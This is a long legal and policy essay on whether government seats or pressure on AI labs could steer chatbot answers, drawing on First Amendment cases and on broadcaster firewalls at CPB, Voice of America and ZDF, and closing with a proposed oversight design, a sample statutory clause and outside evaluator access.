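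In 2018 a federal trial judge in Rhode Island sided with homeowners in a dispute over foreclosures. He reasoned that the government could extend its control of the company for as long as it wished, and so could in practice control it forever, according to *Fannie and Freddie Foreclosures Must Meet Constitutional Due Process Standards*, from the consumer law group NCLC. In a related case, *Montilla v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2021), the First Circuit held that a conservatorship of almost thirteen years was still not permanent control. It reversed the Rhode Island decision for the same reasons.

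These rulings create a problem for anyone designing oversight of a lab. A ten-year limit on government board seats, which sounds safer than having no end date, would also help the lab remain legally private. Users would then probably have no First Amendment claim against the lab during those ten years.

### When the government is responsible for one decision

Under *Blum v. Yaretsky*, a 1982 U.S. Supreme Court case, a government is normally responsible for a single private decision only if it coerced that decision or gave "such significant encouragement, either overt or covert" that the choice was really the government's. Approving the decision is not enough. In *Blum*, nursing home patients in New York sued after their homes decided to move them to less intensive care. The state paid the patients' bills, licensed the homes and penalised homes that kept patients who no longer needed to be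 there. But the Court held that the state was not responsible, because doctors and nursing homes had made the decisions on medical grounds.

Government funding does not change this. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, also from 1982, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a private school's firing of employees was not government action, even though the school depended heavily on public funds. A lab would therefore still count as private even if most of its revenue came from federal contracts.

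A company also does not become part of the government by carrying other people's speech. The nonprofit that runs Manhattan's public access television channels suspended two producers after they made a film criticising it. New York City had chosen the nonprofit for the job, and the borough president appointed two of its 13 directors, but the Supreme Court still ruled that the nonprofit was private. Neither extensive regulation nor a government licence, contract or monopoly makes a company a state actor, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019).

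Under these cases, the government is not responsible for a model's answers just because officials tested it and did not object to its release. If officials refused to clear the model until the lab changed its answers about a war, a court would probably hold the government responsible for the change. The word "covert" in *Blum* means that a demand made in private can count too, if someone can prove it. The obvious person to sue would be the official who made the demand, as the NRA sued Maria Vullo.

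### A board of seven

A hypothetical lab has seven directors, each with one vote, so four votes carry any decision. Its founders incorporated it in the ordinary way under state law.

With one government director, the lab would almost certainly still count as private for First Amendment purposes. The director might have great influence because the other six know whom he represents, but the test in *Lebron* depends on who appoints the majority. A user might have a claim over the lab's decision to soften its model's answers if the director had threatened to delay a launch, but probably not if he had merely argued for the change and three colleagues had agreed.

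On a seven-member board, three government directors would need only one ally to win a vote, and they would lose only if all four other directors opposed them. If two of those four missed a meeting, the government directors would have three of the five votes in the room. This might often amount to control in practice, but the government would still appoint only a minority of the board, and the lab would probably still count as private. A golden share with vetoes and one board seat, as at US Steel, would have the same result.

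Nobody can be sure whether the First Amendment would bind a lab with four government directors. The lab's lawyers would point out that *Lebron* concerned a company the government had created, and that Scalia treated a private company whose shares the government later acquires as a different case. The appeals courts in the Fannie Mae cases also strictly applied his criteria for when a company counts as part of the government.

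A user's lawyers could reply that Scalia was worried about governments using companies to evade the Constitution, and a government can do that with a company it takes over as easily as with one it sets up. In 2015 a federal appeals court treated the West Indian Company, a once-private port business in the US Virgin Islands, as part of the territory's government. The territory had bought all the company's shares, and the territorial legislature had made it a public corporation. The user would have a good chance if Congress passed a law giving the government four permanent seats at a named lab. The user's case would be weaker if the president had negotiated the seats in a contract and could give them up.

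In *Lebron*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because she would have looked only at who rejected the billboard, a vice president for real estate whom the U.S. president had not appointed and the board had not instructed. Most changes to a chatbot come from employees at least as far removed from the board. If the lab is private, a user would have to show a link between one of those employees and a government official.

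### Would users gain if the lab were the government?

Even if a court ruled that the lab was part of the government, users might not get neutral answers. The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing other people's opinions but lets it express its own. A health department can urge people to get vaccinated without giving equal space to vaccine opponents.

Courts decide whether a message is the government's own by looking at the history of that kind of message, whether the public would attribute it to the government, and how far officials shaped it. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the Supreme Court held that Boston could not refuse to fly a Christian group's flag outside city hall, because it had let private groups fly flags there for years with almost no control over them. A lab has more control over a chatbot's answers than Boston had over the flags, because it trains the model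 that writes them. A judge might see those answers as the government's own speech, like the text on an agency's website, and allow the chatbot to praise the president.

Users would have a better argument when the chatbot helps them speak for themselves. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, the majority in that case accepted that the First Amendment may restrict a government that provides a forum for speech. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred federally funded lawyers for the poor from challenging welfare laws, because those lawyers spoke for their clients and not for the government. A government lab whose chatbot wrote flyers for the president's supporters but refused his critics could face a similar challenge.

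Courts generally treat the First Amendment as a protection against the government, so a lab that became part of the government might be unable to use it against the White House. Users may be safer with a private lab that has its own free-speech rights and is willing to use them.

### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

The best precedent for a private lab is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting large social media companies' power to remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state may not change the mix to achieve what it considers a better balance. An order to make a chatbot politically balanced looks much like the Texas law.

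Kagan left open the case of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett went further in a separate opinion, warning that the connection to a human choice may weaken when companies "hand the reins" to machine-learning systems. McMullan and Frazier explain that if a company tells a system only to maximise engagement, it is hard to say that anyone meant to express the resulting feed. A lab that trains its model to discuss abortion in a particular way has made a much more specific choice.

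The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that the First Amendment should protect most AI output. They thought a model's answers could count as its creators' speech, but they put more weight on users' rights to receive information and to use AI to express themselves. This means a restriction on a chatbot could violate its users' rights even if its answers were not the company's own speech.

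The law professor Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when ChatGPT writes a paragraph, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Its creators made it able to say almost anything, including things they have never thought about or would reject. He compares them to parents, who do not speak through their children. He worries that if AI answers were fully protected, courts might strike down the rules needed to stop models from helping with bioterrorism or cyberattacks.

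He would give AI output some protection. If courts treated a chatbot as a tool for writing, like a printing press, restrictions on it would face intermediate scrutiny. If they treated it as something people merely listen to, the government would need only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason. That phrase comes from a 1972 case in which officials had barred a Marxist scholar from the country and the Supreme Court declined to look behind the reason they gave. An official who disliked a chatbot's politics could easily pass this test by citing security.

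Salib's argument is persuasive for a model's answers on subjects its developers never considered, but less so for answers they deliberately shaped, for instance by training the model to follow their instructions on political subjects.

The first rulings on chatbots did not settle the question. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, refused to dismiss a mother's suit against Character Technologies. The mother's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of talking to the company's chatbot. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle. Also in May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against a radio host, Mark Walters. She applied ordinary defamation law, including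 its First Amendment protections for speakers, and did not need to decide whose speech the answer was.

### The model specification

Labs may have a stronger claim to protection for the document that guides a model's behaviour. McMullan and Frazier argue that a values-rich model specification contains protected speech, whatever courts decide about the model's answers. Identifiable people write it, the company publishes it under its own name, and the public argues about it. By their account, OpenAI's specification allows some white lies, while Anthropic's forbids almost all of them. That choice expresses a view about honesty. An instruction to be careful with medical advice expresses much less, so a court might treat it more like a product manual.

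The government could argue that a specification is a set of machine instructions that happens to be in English. Courts have given computer code only intermediate protection when a law targets what the code does. McMullan and Frazier think this argument would fail for a specification's most expressive parts but might succeed for its practical ones.

Their theory protects the specification better than it protects users, because an official could leave the specification alone and ask for a new output filter or a different system prompt. The theory also covers only some labs, since by their count only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents of this kind.

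### Which rules would survive

A rule that depends on viewpoint is the easiest to challenge. McMullan and Frazier imagine a law that would require specifications to forbid "wokeness" and make companies certify their models as "biased" or "non-biased" on a government benchmark. That law would face strict scrutiny and probably fail. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit rejected a rule that made manufacturers say whether their products were "conflict free", a much less political label than "non-biased".

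Safety rules can face strict scrutiny too. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Court applied it to rules that single out a subject, even if they favour no side. A ban on instructions for making a pathogen singles out a subject, so if a model's answers are fully protected speech, the ban would have to pass strict scrutiny, and it might well do so. In 2010 the Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even when the training concerned peaceful ways to settle disputes. AI companies have also helped the government's case by emphasising how dangerous their own technology could be.

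A rule that makes a lab get a licence before releasing a model could also be challenged as a prior restraint, which stops speech before anyone hears it. Courts are especially suspicious of such restraints. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that release licensing would probably survive as an administrative procedure even if the First Amendment protects models. They think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They are less confident about classifying AI research as secret, because courts would presume that unconstitutional unless publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Both work for organisations concerned about dangerous AI, and they wrote the paper to help lawmakers restrict it.

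Courts distrust licensing laws that let officials refuse for almost any reason, because officials can then block a message they dislike and hide their motive. A licensing law that listed specific dangers, set a deadline for decisions and allowed a quick appeal would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than one that told officials to protect "national security".

| Requirement | Likely legal test | Likely result |
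|---|---|---|
| Specification must reject a named ideology | Strict scrutiny | Struck down |
| Company must certify its model as "unbiased" | Strict scrutiny, as forced speech | Struck down |
| Company must publish its specification | Lenient test for factual disclosures | Upheld |
| Model must not help produce child sexual abuse material | Little or none, because the First Amendment does not protect such material | Upheld |
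| Model must not explain how to make a pathogen | Disputed, from strict scrutiny to a lenient test | Probably upheld if narrow |
| Lab needs a licence to release a model | Rules on prior restraint, if they apply | Depends on clear standards and quick appeals |

The table covers only written rules, not demands that a director makes in conversation.

### Who would sue?

The lab would be best placed to sue, but its board would have to authorise the suit. On the imagined seven-member board with three government directors, all four other directors would have to vote for it unless the government directors recused themselves. They should do so, because the suit would be against the government that appointed them, but by then they might already know the lab's plans.

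Directors of a Delaware company owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, whoever appointed them. A government director who damaged the company to help the president would breach that duty. But he could argue that softer answers from the model protect the company from retaliation, and he might be right, since he knows the people who would retaliate. The other directors might sincerely agree, having seen how much Anthropic stood to lose in its dispute with the Pentagon. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision by directors who have no personal conflict of interest.

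OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. This duty gives their boards a good reason to resist political control, but users cannot force them to, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce this duty.

Users and dismissed employees would have to sue the official, and could gain little even if they won. Herron sought damages from Fannie Mae and its managers, arguing that they were federal actors. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people cannot claim damages from federal officers for retaliating against their speech unless Congress passes a law allowing it. Vullo was a state official, so she could face a damages claim under an older law. A user suing a federal director could realistically hope only for a court order to stop the pressure, and since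 *Murthy* that requires proof that the pressure is likely to continue. A court might therefore have no remedy against a director who asked for a change once, got it and never raised it again.

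## Have legal firewalls protected public broadcasters?

The Constitution may not stop a government director from quietly asking for a softer answer, but Congress can write more specific rules, as it has for broadcasters that the government funds. These rules, called firewalls, bar a funder or overseer from directing editorial decisions. One covers domestic public radio and television, and another covers Voice of America, the government's international news service. Both have come under severe strain since 2020.

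### Public radio and television

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) to pass federal money to local stations. The *Public Broadcasting Act of 1967* made CPB a private nonprofit, not a government agency, to give public broadcasting "maximum protection from extraneous interference and control". The act also barred CPB from broadcasting anything itself.

The firewall is section 398 of the Communications Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Federal interference or control* (2022). Under it, nothing in the public broadcasting law authorises a federal officer "to exercise any direction, supervision, or control over public telecommunications", or over CPB and the stations it funds. This is weaker than a ban, because it sets no penalty and an official might find authority in another law. It also restrains only federal departments and officials, not Congress.

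The firewall did help restrain a regulator. The act calls for objectivity and balance in programmes on controversial subjects, and a conservative group, Accuracy in Media, wanted the Federal Communications Commission to enforce this against two programmes. Relying partly on section 398, the D.C. Circuit (1975) held that CPB had to respect the requirement but that the commission could not enforce it. Congress had set a standard of political balance without letting the body that licenses stations enforce it. Under Trump's 2025 order on neutral AI, by contrast, the agencies that buy a model also judge its neutrality.

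Presidents could still influence programmes through money and appointments. In 1972 President Nixon, who thought public television was biased against him, vetoed CPB's funding. The head of CPB resigned, and early in 1973 its board, which included new Nixon appointees, stopped funding most current affairs programmes. Congress later began approving CPB's money two years ahead, so that a government could not quickly punish broadcasters for a programme it disliked.

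### The ban on editorials

For years, Section 399 of the same law also barred noncommercial stations that took CPB money from "editorializing", or stating their own opinions. The Pacifica Foundation, which owned several radio stations, challenged the ban with the League of Women Voters of California and a congressman. The Supreme Court struck it down 5–4 in *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984).

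The government had argued that without the ban, stations dependent on federal money might broadcast government propaganda. Justice William Brennan replied that CPB's structure and section 398 already reduced this danger. The ban was also poorly suited to preventing it, since a station that could not state its own view could still invite guests who shared it.

Brennan's main objection was that, under the condition, a station that got 1% of its income from CPB could not publish any editorial, even with private money. He suggested that Congress could let stations set up affiliates that would use other funds to publish editorials. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought Congress had simply chosen not to subsidise editorials. Congress removed the ban in 1988, according to notes in the U.S. Code, though stations still may not support or oppose candidates.

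If a small federal contract restricted what an AI lab's public chatbot could discuss, the lab could cite this ruling and the 2013 case on HIV and AIDS funding.

### The order against NPR and PBS

In Executive Order 14290 of 1 May 2025, Trump told CPB and every federal agency to stop funding National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS) because he considered their coverage biased. CPB replied that it was not a federal agency and that the president had no authority over it.

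CPB may have been less firm in private. NPR accused it of taking back $36 million for satellite distribution to please the White House, which CPB denied. The two settled that November, according to TheWrap's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Executive Order Defunding NPR, PBS*. If NPR was right, the firewall did not stop CPB, which was supposed to protect the broadcasters, from complying with the White House's wishes in advance.

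In July 2025 Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion it had already approved for the next two years of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB). Advance funding had given public media some protection from a sudden cut, but only as long as Congress didn't take the money back. CPB laid off most of its staff, and in January 2026 its board voted to dissolve it. A court might have intervened if Congress had cut off a single network for its opinions. But nobody has a constitutional right to a subsidy, and judges rarely look for a hidden motive in a law that ends funding for a whole system.

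Judge Randolph Moss ruled for NPR and PBS on 31 March 2026. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supported the broadcasters, he held that the order violated the First Amendment because the government may not use its power, including its control of funding, to punish expression it dislikes. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he found it "difficult to conceive of clearer evidence" that an action was aimed at viewpoints. That evidence included Trump's social media posts, NPR's lawyer Theodore Boutrous said in The National Law Journal's *Boutrous Social Media Helps Gibson Dunn Capsize Trumps EO Against NPR* (2026). A similar order would be much harder to defeat in court if the president had kept his reasons private.

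The ruling came too late for CPB, which had already voted to dissolve, so Moss treated the claim about its funding as moot. He barred other agencies from enforcing the order's ban on funding they provide, but he could not restore the money Congress had taken away. The White House called the ruling ridiculous and implied that it would appeal, according to News From The States.

Some stations have laid off staff and cut programmes, but NPR and PBS have stayed on the air, according to WTTW News' *Trump's Move to End Federal Funding for NPR and PBS Was Unconstitutional*. Money from donors, sponsors and member stations probably did more to keep them going than section 398 did.

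### Voice of America's firewall

Voice of America (VOA) is part of the government, while several of its sister networks, such as Radio Free Asia, are private nonprofits that depend on federal grants. Congress wrote the first version of their firewall in 1973, after Radio Free Europe had moved from secret CIA funding to open funding. Howell (2020), in *Turner v. U.S. Agency for Global Media*, describes how the firewall later changed.

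In 1985 Congress told the supervising board to avoid "even the appearance of involvement in daily operational decisions" at Radio Free Europe. A 1994 law brought all the networks under one board and replaced that wording with a weaker requirement to "respect the professional independence and integrity" of the broadcasters. People in both parties came to think the bipartisan board had managed the agency badly, so in 2016 Congress gave the board's powers to a single chief executive chosen by the president. The firewall meant to limit those powers remained in law.

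The law never made Voice of America (VOA) independent of government policy. Its broadcasts must be consistent with the broad aims of American foreign policy, and it must carry editorials that present the government's views. Because these run as editorials, the government can make its case without presenting it as news.

### Michael Pack's seven months

Michael Pack, Trump's choice to run the parent agency, took office in June 2020. Within days, a rule setting out how the agency understood the firewall took effect. In August, Pack put the rule's author, the agency's general counsel, on leave. On 26 October he repealed the rule, 50 minutes before government lawyers filed their response to a lawsuit by agency staff.

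The staff described repeated interference in newsrooms, and the government did not dispute their account at that stage. One of Pack's aides asked to attend news meetings and wanted to know which journalist was working on each story. Officials investigated a video by VOA's Urdu service about Joe Biden, then Trump's election opponent. An editor was put on leave and four contractors lost their jobs. Officials did not investigate a similar Spanish-language video that promoted Trump.

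Afterwards, without being ordered to, an Urdu-service journalist took down other videos, including coverage of the protests over George Floyd's death. The journalist allegedly feared how officials would see them. A senior newsroom manager wrote that staff were at least as worried about self-censorship as about bias.

Pack also gave a security reason for ending routine visa approvals for VOA's foreign journalists, saying on a podcast that journalism was "a great cover for a spy".

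Judge Beryl Howell granted a preliminary injunction on 20 November 2020. She thought federal employment law probably barred the claims that relied directly on the firewall, but VOA's programme director, Kelu Chao, could sue under the First Amendment. In such cases a court weighs employees' speech against the agency's need to run efficiently. Howell reasoned that the firewall supported Chao's side because it showed Congress had already decided that officials did not need day-to-day control of a newsroom.

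| Pack's action | Howell's ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or reassigning individual editors and journalists | Blocked | The law let him choose the agency's staff, not the networks' |
| Questioning journalists directly about their coverage | Blocked | He could monitor coverage in less intrusive ways |
| Investigating particular stories | Blocked | Agency policy left the first inquiry to the network |
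| Putting the general counsel on leave | Allowed | The lawyer worked for the agency |
| Reviewing visas case by case | Allowed | Another law limits the hiring of foreigners |
| Posting government editorials on VOA's home page | Allowed | The law requires VOA to carry them |
| Freezing budgets | Allowed | The chief executive controls the agency's money |

Howell accepted that the visa policy gave foreign journalists a reason to please Pack, but she let it stand because he had a lawful job to do. Staff at an AI lab could have a similar reason to please an overseer who controlled their security clearances.

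Pack resigned in January 2021, when Biden became president. By then Congress had responded to his removal of several network heads by passing a law that barred anyone from appointing or removing VOA's director without a majority vote of a bipartisan advisory board.

### The dismantling of Voice of America

In January 2025 Trump removed six of that board's seven members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Blocks US Officials From Firing Voice of America Director* (2025), so the board could no longer approve anything. On 14 March he ordered VOA's parent agency to shrink to the minimum the law required. The agency put 1,042 employees on leave and suspended VOA's broadcasts, according to Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*, a page run by VOA supporters. VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz, was among those put on leave.

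The administration has lost most of the main rulings, but VOA has recovered very little. In *Widakuswara v. Lake* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), Judge Royce Lamberth held that Kari Lake, the Trump ally who had run the agency, had served unlawfully. He based the decision on the rules for appointing officials, not on the firewall. It voided her layoffs and cuts to broadcasting, according to Axios' *Judge rules Kari Lake's tenure leading USAGM was invalid* (2026).

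Ten days later, on 17 March, Lamberth ordered the government to restore VOA's operations and bring back more than 1,000 employees. Two weeks later, an appeals court halted the return of staff (Cronkite News, 2026). In September, Lamberth was still asking government lawyers why they would not tell him what had happened to the agency. The lawyers have since argued that parts of the litigation are moot because the agency has changed its policies, according to Save VOA.

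Officials largely closed Voice of America even though Congress still funded it, giving its parent agency $653 million for the 2026 budget year.

The private networks had some success protecting their funding. In May 2025 the full D.C. Circuit ruled in favour of Radio Free Asia and the Middle East Broadcasting Networks by lifting stays in their grant disputes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Abramowitz v. Lake*. Radio Free Asia still suspended its news service that October because it could not count on further money.

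The law passed after Pack's tenure did protect Abramowitz from dismissal. On 10 November 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency could not fire him without the board's approval, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026). *Appeals court blocks Trump administration's firing of VOA director* (Keys, 2026) explains that the court upheld the requirement partly because the president can remove the board's members, and so keeps some indirect control. But the ruling did not return Abramowitz from leave, and by then VOA was broadcasting in eight languages, down from 49.

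Officials may also be directing the coverage that remains. In March 2026 several VOA journalists sued, alleging that the administration had turned the surviving service into a voice for propaganda (Bauder, *Voice of America journalists allege Trump is making news outlet a propaganda source*, 2026). The writers' group PEN America says it joined the suit to defend the public's right to receive news free from viewpoint discrimination (*Newhouse v. USAGM*, 2026). The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. If the allegations are true, the layoffs made interference easier by leaving fewer editors to object.

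### Germany's limit on state-linked members

German law restricts who supervises a public broadcaster and what the supervisors may do. ZDF, a national broadcaster, has a large television council drawn from parties, churches, unions and other groups, and a smaller administrative council that approves some senior appointments. In 2009 politicians on the smaller council, led by the conservative premier of Hesse, Roland Koch, blocked a new contract for the editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender. Koch cited falling news audiences, but critics saw a party trying to control a newsroom.

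Two German states challenged the rules governing the public broadcaster ZDF in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 25 March 2014 that they violated the constitution's guarantee of free broadcasting. State-linked members held about 44% of the seats on ZDF's television council. The court limited them to a third of the seats on each supervisory body and its committees, and counted party representatives as well as officials as state-linked.

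The judges still allowed some politicians on these bodies, because they too represent part of the public and members from rival parties can check one another. The danger was that they would vote as a bloc. ZDF's most important votes need a three-fifths majority, so a bloc with 44% could stop a decision, while one with a third could not. The court also said that governments must not decisively influence the choice of the other members. One judge, Andreas Paulus, wanted to keep members of governments off these bodies almost entirely.

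It is hard to tell how much the change helped. The states cut the television council from 77 members to 60 and met the limit, and no dispute as prominent as Brender's has followed. But members still met in two informal "circles of friends", one left-leaning and one conservative. When the council chose a new director in 2021, German newspapers described the leading candidates as the circles' favourites. A union or church representative can share a party's aims without holding office in it.

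German law also protects ZDF's funding. Households pay a monthly charge, and an independent commission calculates how much the broadcasters need. In 2020 the state of Saxony-Anhalt blocked an 86-cent increase in the charge. The Constitutional Court imposed the increase the following year because the constitution requires the states to fund public broadcasting adequately. CPB had no comparable right when Congress withdrew its funding.

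On a lab's board of seven, the German limit would allow two government directors. It would not restrain the holder of a golden share.

### Threats to a company with its own revenue

The American firewalls have given courts a legal basis to act when officials interfere directly with journalists, but they have done little to stop officials or Congress from cutting off money, sidelining a director or closing a service. An AI company would face a different mix of these threats.

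A lab funded by its customers has no annual grant for Congress to withdraw. It could lose federal contracts, and Anthropic's experience shows that the damage can spread to private customers, but the lab would still have other income. Officials put Abramowitz on leave, but they cannot do the same to a private company's chief executive. They can still call for a resignation, as Trump did at Intel.

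The power to stop a model's release is the nearest equivalent to closing a broadcaster. A ban on editorial orders would not have prevented the Commerce Department's action against Fable 5. Relying on private revenue may make a lab more vulnerable to this power than a publicly funded broadcaster is. VOA's parent agency still received its money from Congress while most of its broadcasts were off the air, but a lab stops earning from a model as soon as customers lose access to it.

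## Can oversight give access without authority over content?

Congress could let a security body see almost everything inside an AI lab without giving it any say in the model's political answers. No American law does this yet, though nuclear inspectors work in a similar way.

The table shows one possible design. Oversight could become political control in four steps: the overseer has leverage, an official makes a request, the company complies, and no one detects and reverses the change. Each part of the design makes at least one of these steps less likely, but each could also reduce safety.

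| Part of the design | Link it weakens | Possible cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| A closed list of powers: checking weight security, testing for dangerous capabilities, receiving incident reports | Leverage | A danger missing from the list has to wait for Congress |
| No consent right over the model specification, beyond a few safety rules | Request | Overseers cannot order a fix to a risky instruction that breaks no listed rule |
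| A firewall clause with penalties | Request | Nervous officials may avoid useful conversations about refusals |
| A log of official contacts about a model's answers, published after a delay | Detection | Entries may point attackers to weak spots |
| Written reasons | Request and detection | Officials lose time in an emergency |
| Staggered, cross-party appointments | Request | Vacancies and deadlock can stop the work |
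| Regular rotation of staff | Leverage | Inspectors leave just as they get to know a lab |
| A right to complain to a court and to Congress | Compliance | Labs may sue to delay a justified order |

Rotating inspectors mainly stops them from growing too friendly with a lab, but it also limits the private influence any one of them can build up.

### What overseers could ask for

The list of powers would have no catch-all for "other risks to national security". Within those powers, access should be wide. Someone testing for bioweapons knowledge may need the model without its safeguards, along with its training data and the lab's own results. OpenAI's blueprint already includes duties that would fit on the list, such as reporting dangerous model behaviour and unauthorised access to weights.

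The model specification needs particular protection because it is easy to target. McMullan and Frazier point out that a legislator's aide could mark it up like a bill, without consulting an engineer. A single edit would affect everything a future model learns, and a politician could present that edit to voters as an achievement.

Leaving the specification to the labs gives the public little say in it. Frazier objects in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (2026) that a few unrepresentative employees write such documents behind closed doors and that nobody outside the labs enforces them. But he also sees a serious risk that biased actors could capture the documents. He raises the possibility that the public should set the outer limits and let models differ within them.

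The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose something similar in *A Thousand AI Constitutions*. As McMullan and Frazier summarise it, labs would write many different specifications on top of a shared "kernel" of minimal rules. The kernel might require models to follow the law, be honest, accept human correction and avoid causing mass destruction. McMullan and Frazier think the government could regulate this kernel more safely than the rest of a specification, because its rules express little about a company's values.

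Some of those four rules would be safer to hand to officials than others. The ban on mass destruction is plainly a safety rule. The effect of the rule on accepting correction depends on whose correction counts, and the rule would become a tool of political control if it were the president's. Anyone enforcing honesty would have to decide what is true, and critics raised that objection to the Federal Trade Commission's proposal on AI accuracy. A duty to follow the law would be neutral only if the laws that Congress and the states passed were neutral too.

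A cautious Congress might therefore require only the ban on mass destruction and a rule that models must not resist shutdown by their developers. It could leave dishonesty to ordinary fraud and defamation law. It could also regulate what models do and let each lab decide how to comply, so that officials would have no reason to edit a lab's specification.

### A sample clause

A firewall built on these lines might read:

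> The Office may inspect a developer's security, test its models for the dangers listed in this Act, and order it to correct a breach of a listed safety rule. A safety rule may restrict only help with a named harm, and must apply in the same way whatever opinion the user or the model expresses. No federal official may otherwise require, request or reward a change in a model's answers to the public or in its model specification. Any official who contacts a developer about its model's answers must do so in writing, give reasons, and enter the contact in the log.

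The words "to the public" leave agencies free to specify the chatbots they buy for their own staff.

Suppose testers find that a model will give a working protocol for making a pathogen spread more easily. The Office can order the lab to block the protocol because it helps with a named harm, whatever the user's opinions. The lab might respond with a crude filter that also blocks discussion of whether such research should be legal. The Office could not have ordered that, and readers of the log could see that the lab had blocked more than the order required.

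A White House aide who asks the lab to soften its answers about a war violates the clause's third sentence. The aide can't justify the request by calling the answers enemy propaganda, because an opinion about a war is not help with a named harm. Offering a faster safety review in return is also illegal because it is a reward. But the clause doesn't cover an official who lets the review run late without asking for anything.

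False voting dates are a harder case. A rule against them would satisfy the second sentence, so Congress could add it to the list, but it seems better to leave it off. Adding it would give a security body a role in elections, which is how CISA came to forward complaints about speech. The clause binds only federal officials, so a state election office could still send the lab the correct date. The drawback is that a hostile state attorney general could also write to labs, as Missouri's did in 2025.

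The clause also needs a penalty, which the firewall for public broadcasting lacks. A tougher model is a 1998 tax law that makes it a crime for the president, the vice president or their staff to ask the Internal Revenue Service to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Tax officials who receive such a request must report it to an inspector general. A similar law for AI would share the tax law's weakness, because the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would decide whether to prosecute. The AI law should leave officials free to criticise a chatbot in public, where everyone can judge what they say.

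### The log and the right to complain

The official and the lab should each have to file an entry for every contact, so that if one fails to file, the other's entry will expose the gap. An entry would name the official, describe the request and the reasons for it, and record what the lab did. The log would not reveal a conversation that both sides hid, but each would be trusting the other to keep quiet about a breach of the law.

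If entries became public only after a 90-day delay, voters would not learn of a September request until after a November election. Senior members of both parties on the relevant committees should therefore see entries immediately.

Some log entries would contain technical details that only an attacker could use, and someone has to decide what to remove. Khan noticed the same gap in OpenAI's blueprint, which would have a lab write its own safety report and choose what to redact. She wants someone to settle disputes over redactions and the lab to file a confidential full version with a regulator. A judge would be a better choice than an agency to decide what to remove from the log, because the log would include the agency's own requests.

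A right to sue could fix some of the problems that defeated earlier plaintiffs. Congress could set fixed damages for each breach, payable by the government, so that a lab or a dismissed employee would not have to prove that the pressure was likely to continue. Employees with security clearances would need a protected way to take classified complaints to Congress. An order based on a lab's failure of a named safety test could stay in force during the case, to stop labs from suing merely to delay it.

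These rights would help most at a lab that wants to resist. A board that gave in willingly would not sue, so employees would need to be able to complain without its permission.

### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Suppose five commissioners ran the Office, with one term ending each year and no more than three members from one party. A new president would have to wait for a third vacancy before appointing a majority. This protection disappears if the president can dismiss commissioners before their terms end.

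The Federal Trade Commission has similar rules on party balance, and its founding law lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025, Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but that September the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to let Trump keep her out of office while it considered her case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. It also agreed to decide whether to overrule the 1935 decision. At the argument in December, most justices seemed sympathetic to the president.

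The practical effect was clear well before the litigation ended. Neither of the Democrats Trump had fired took part when the commission approved its AI accuracy proposal in July 2026. A law on AI oversight should therefore work even if the president can remove every commissioner at will.

A duty to explain removals would not be enough. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, but Trump fired about 17 of them in January 2025 without doing so. A judge found the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone.

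Congress could instead place the inspectors in its own branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and whom only Congress can remove. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so these inspectors could examine a lab and report on it but could not order it to do anything. This would separate access from authority, but another body, probably under the president, would have to act on their findings. Congress can also be partisan, so both parties would need equal rights to see the reports.

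Another option is to make the power to stop a release lapse whenever the Office has no members from one of the two main parties. Firing the opposition's commissioners would then not help a president control a lab, but a president who wanted no safety oversight could end it by firing them.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The president cannot remove private evaluators, because they do not work for the president. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge.

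Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, who have company equipment and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into those categories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

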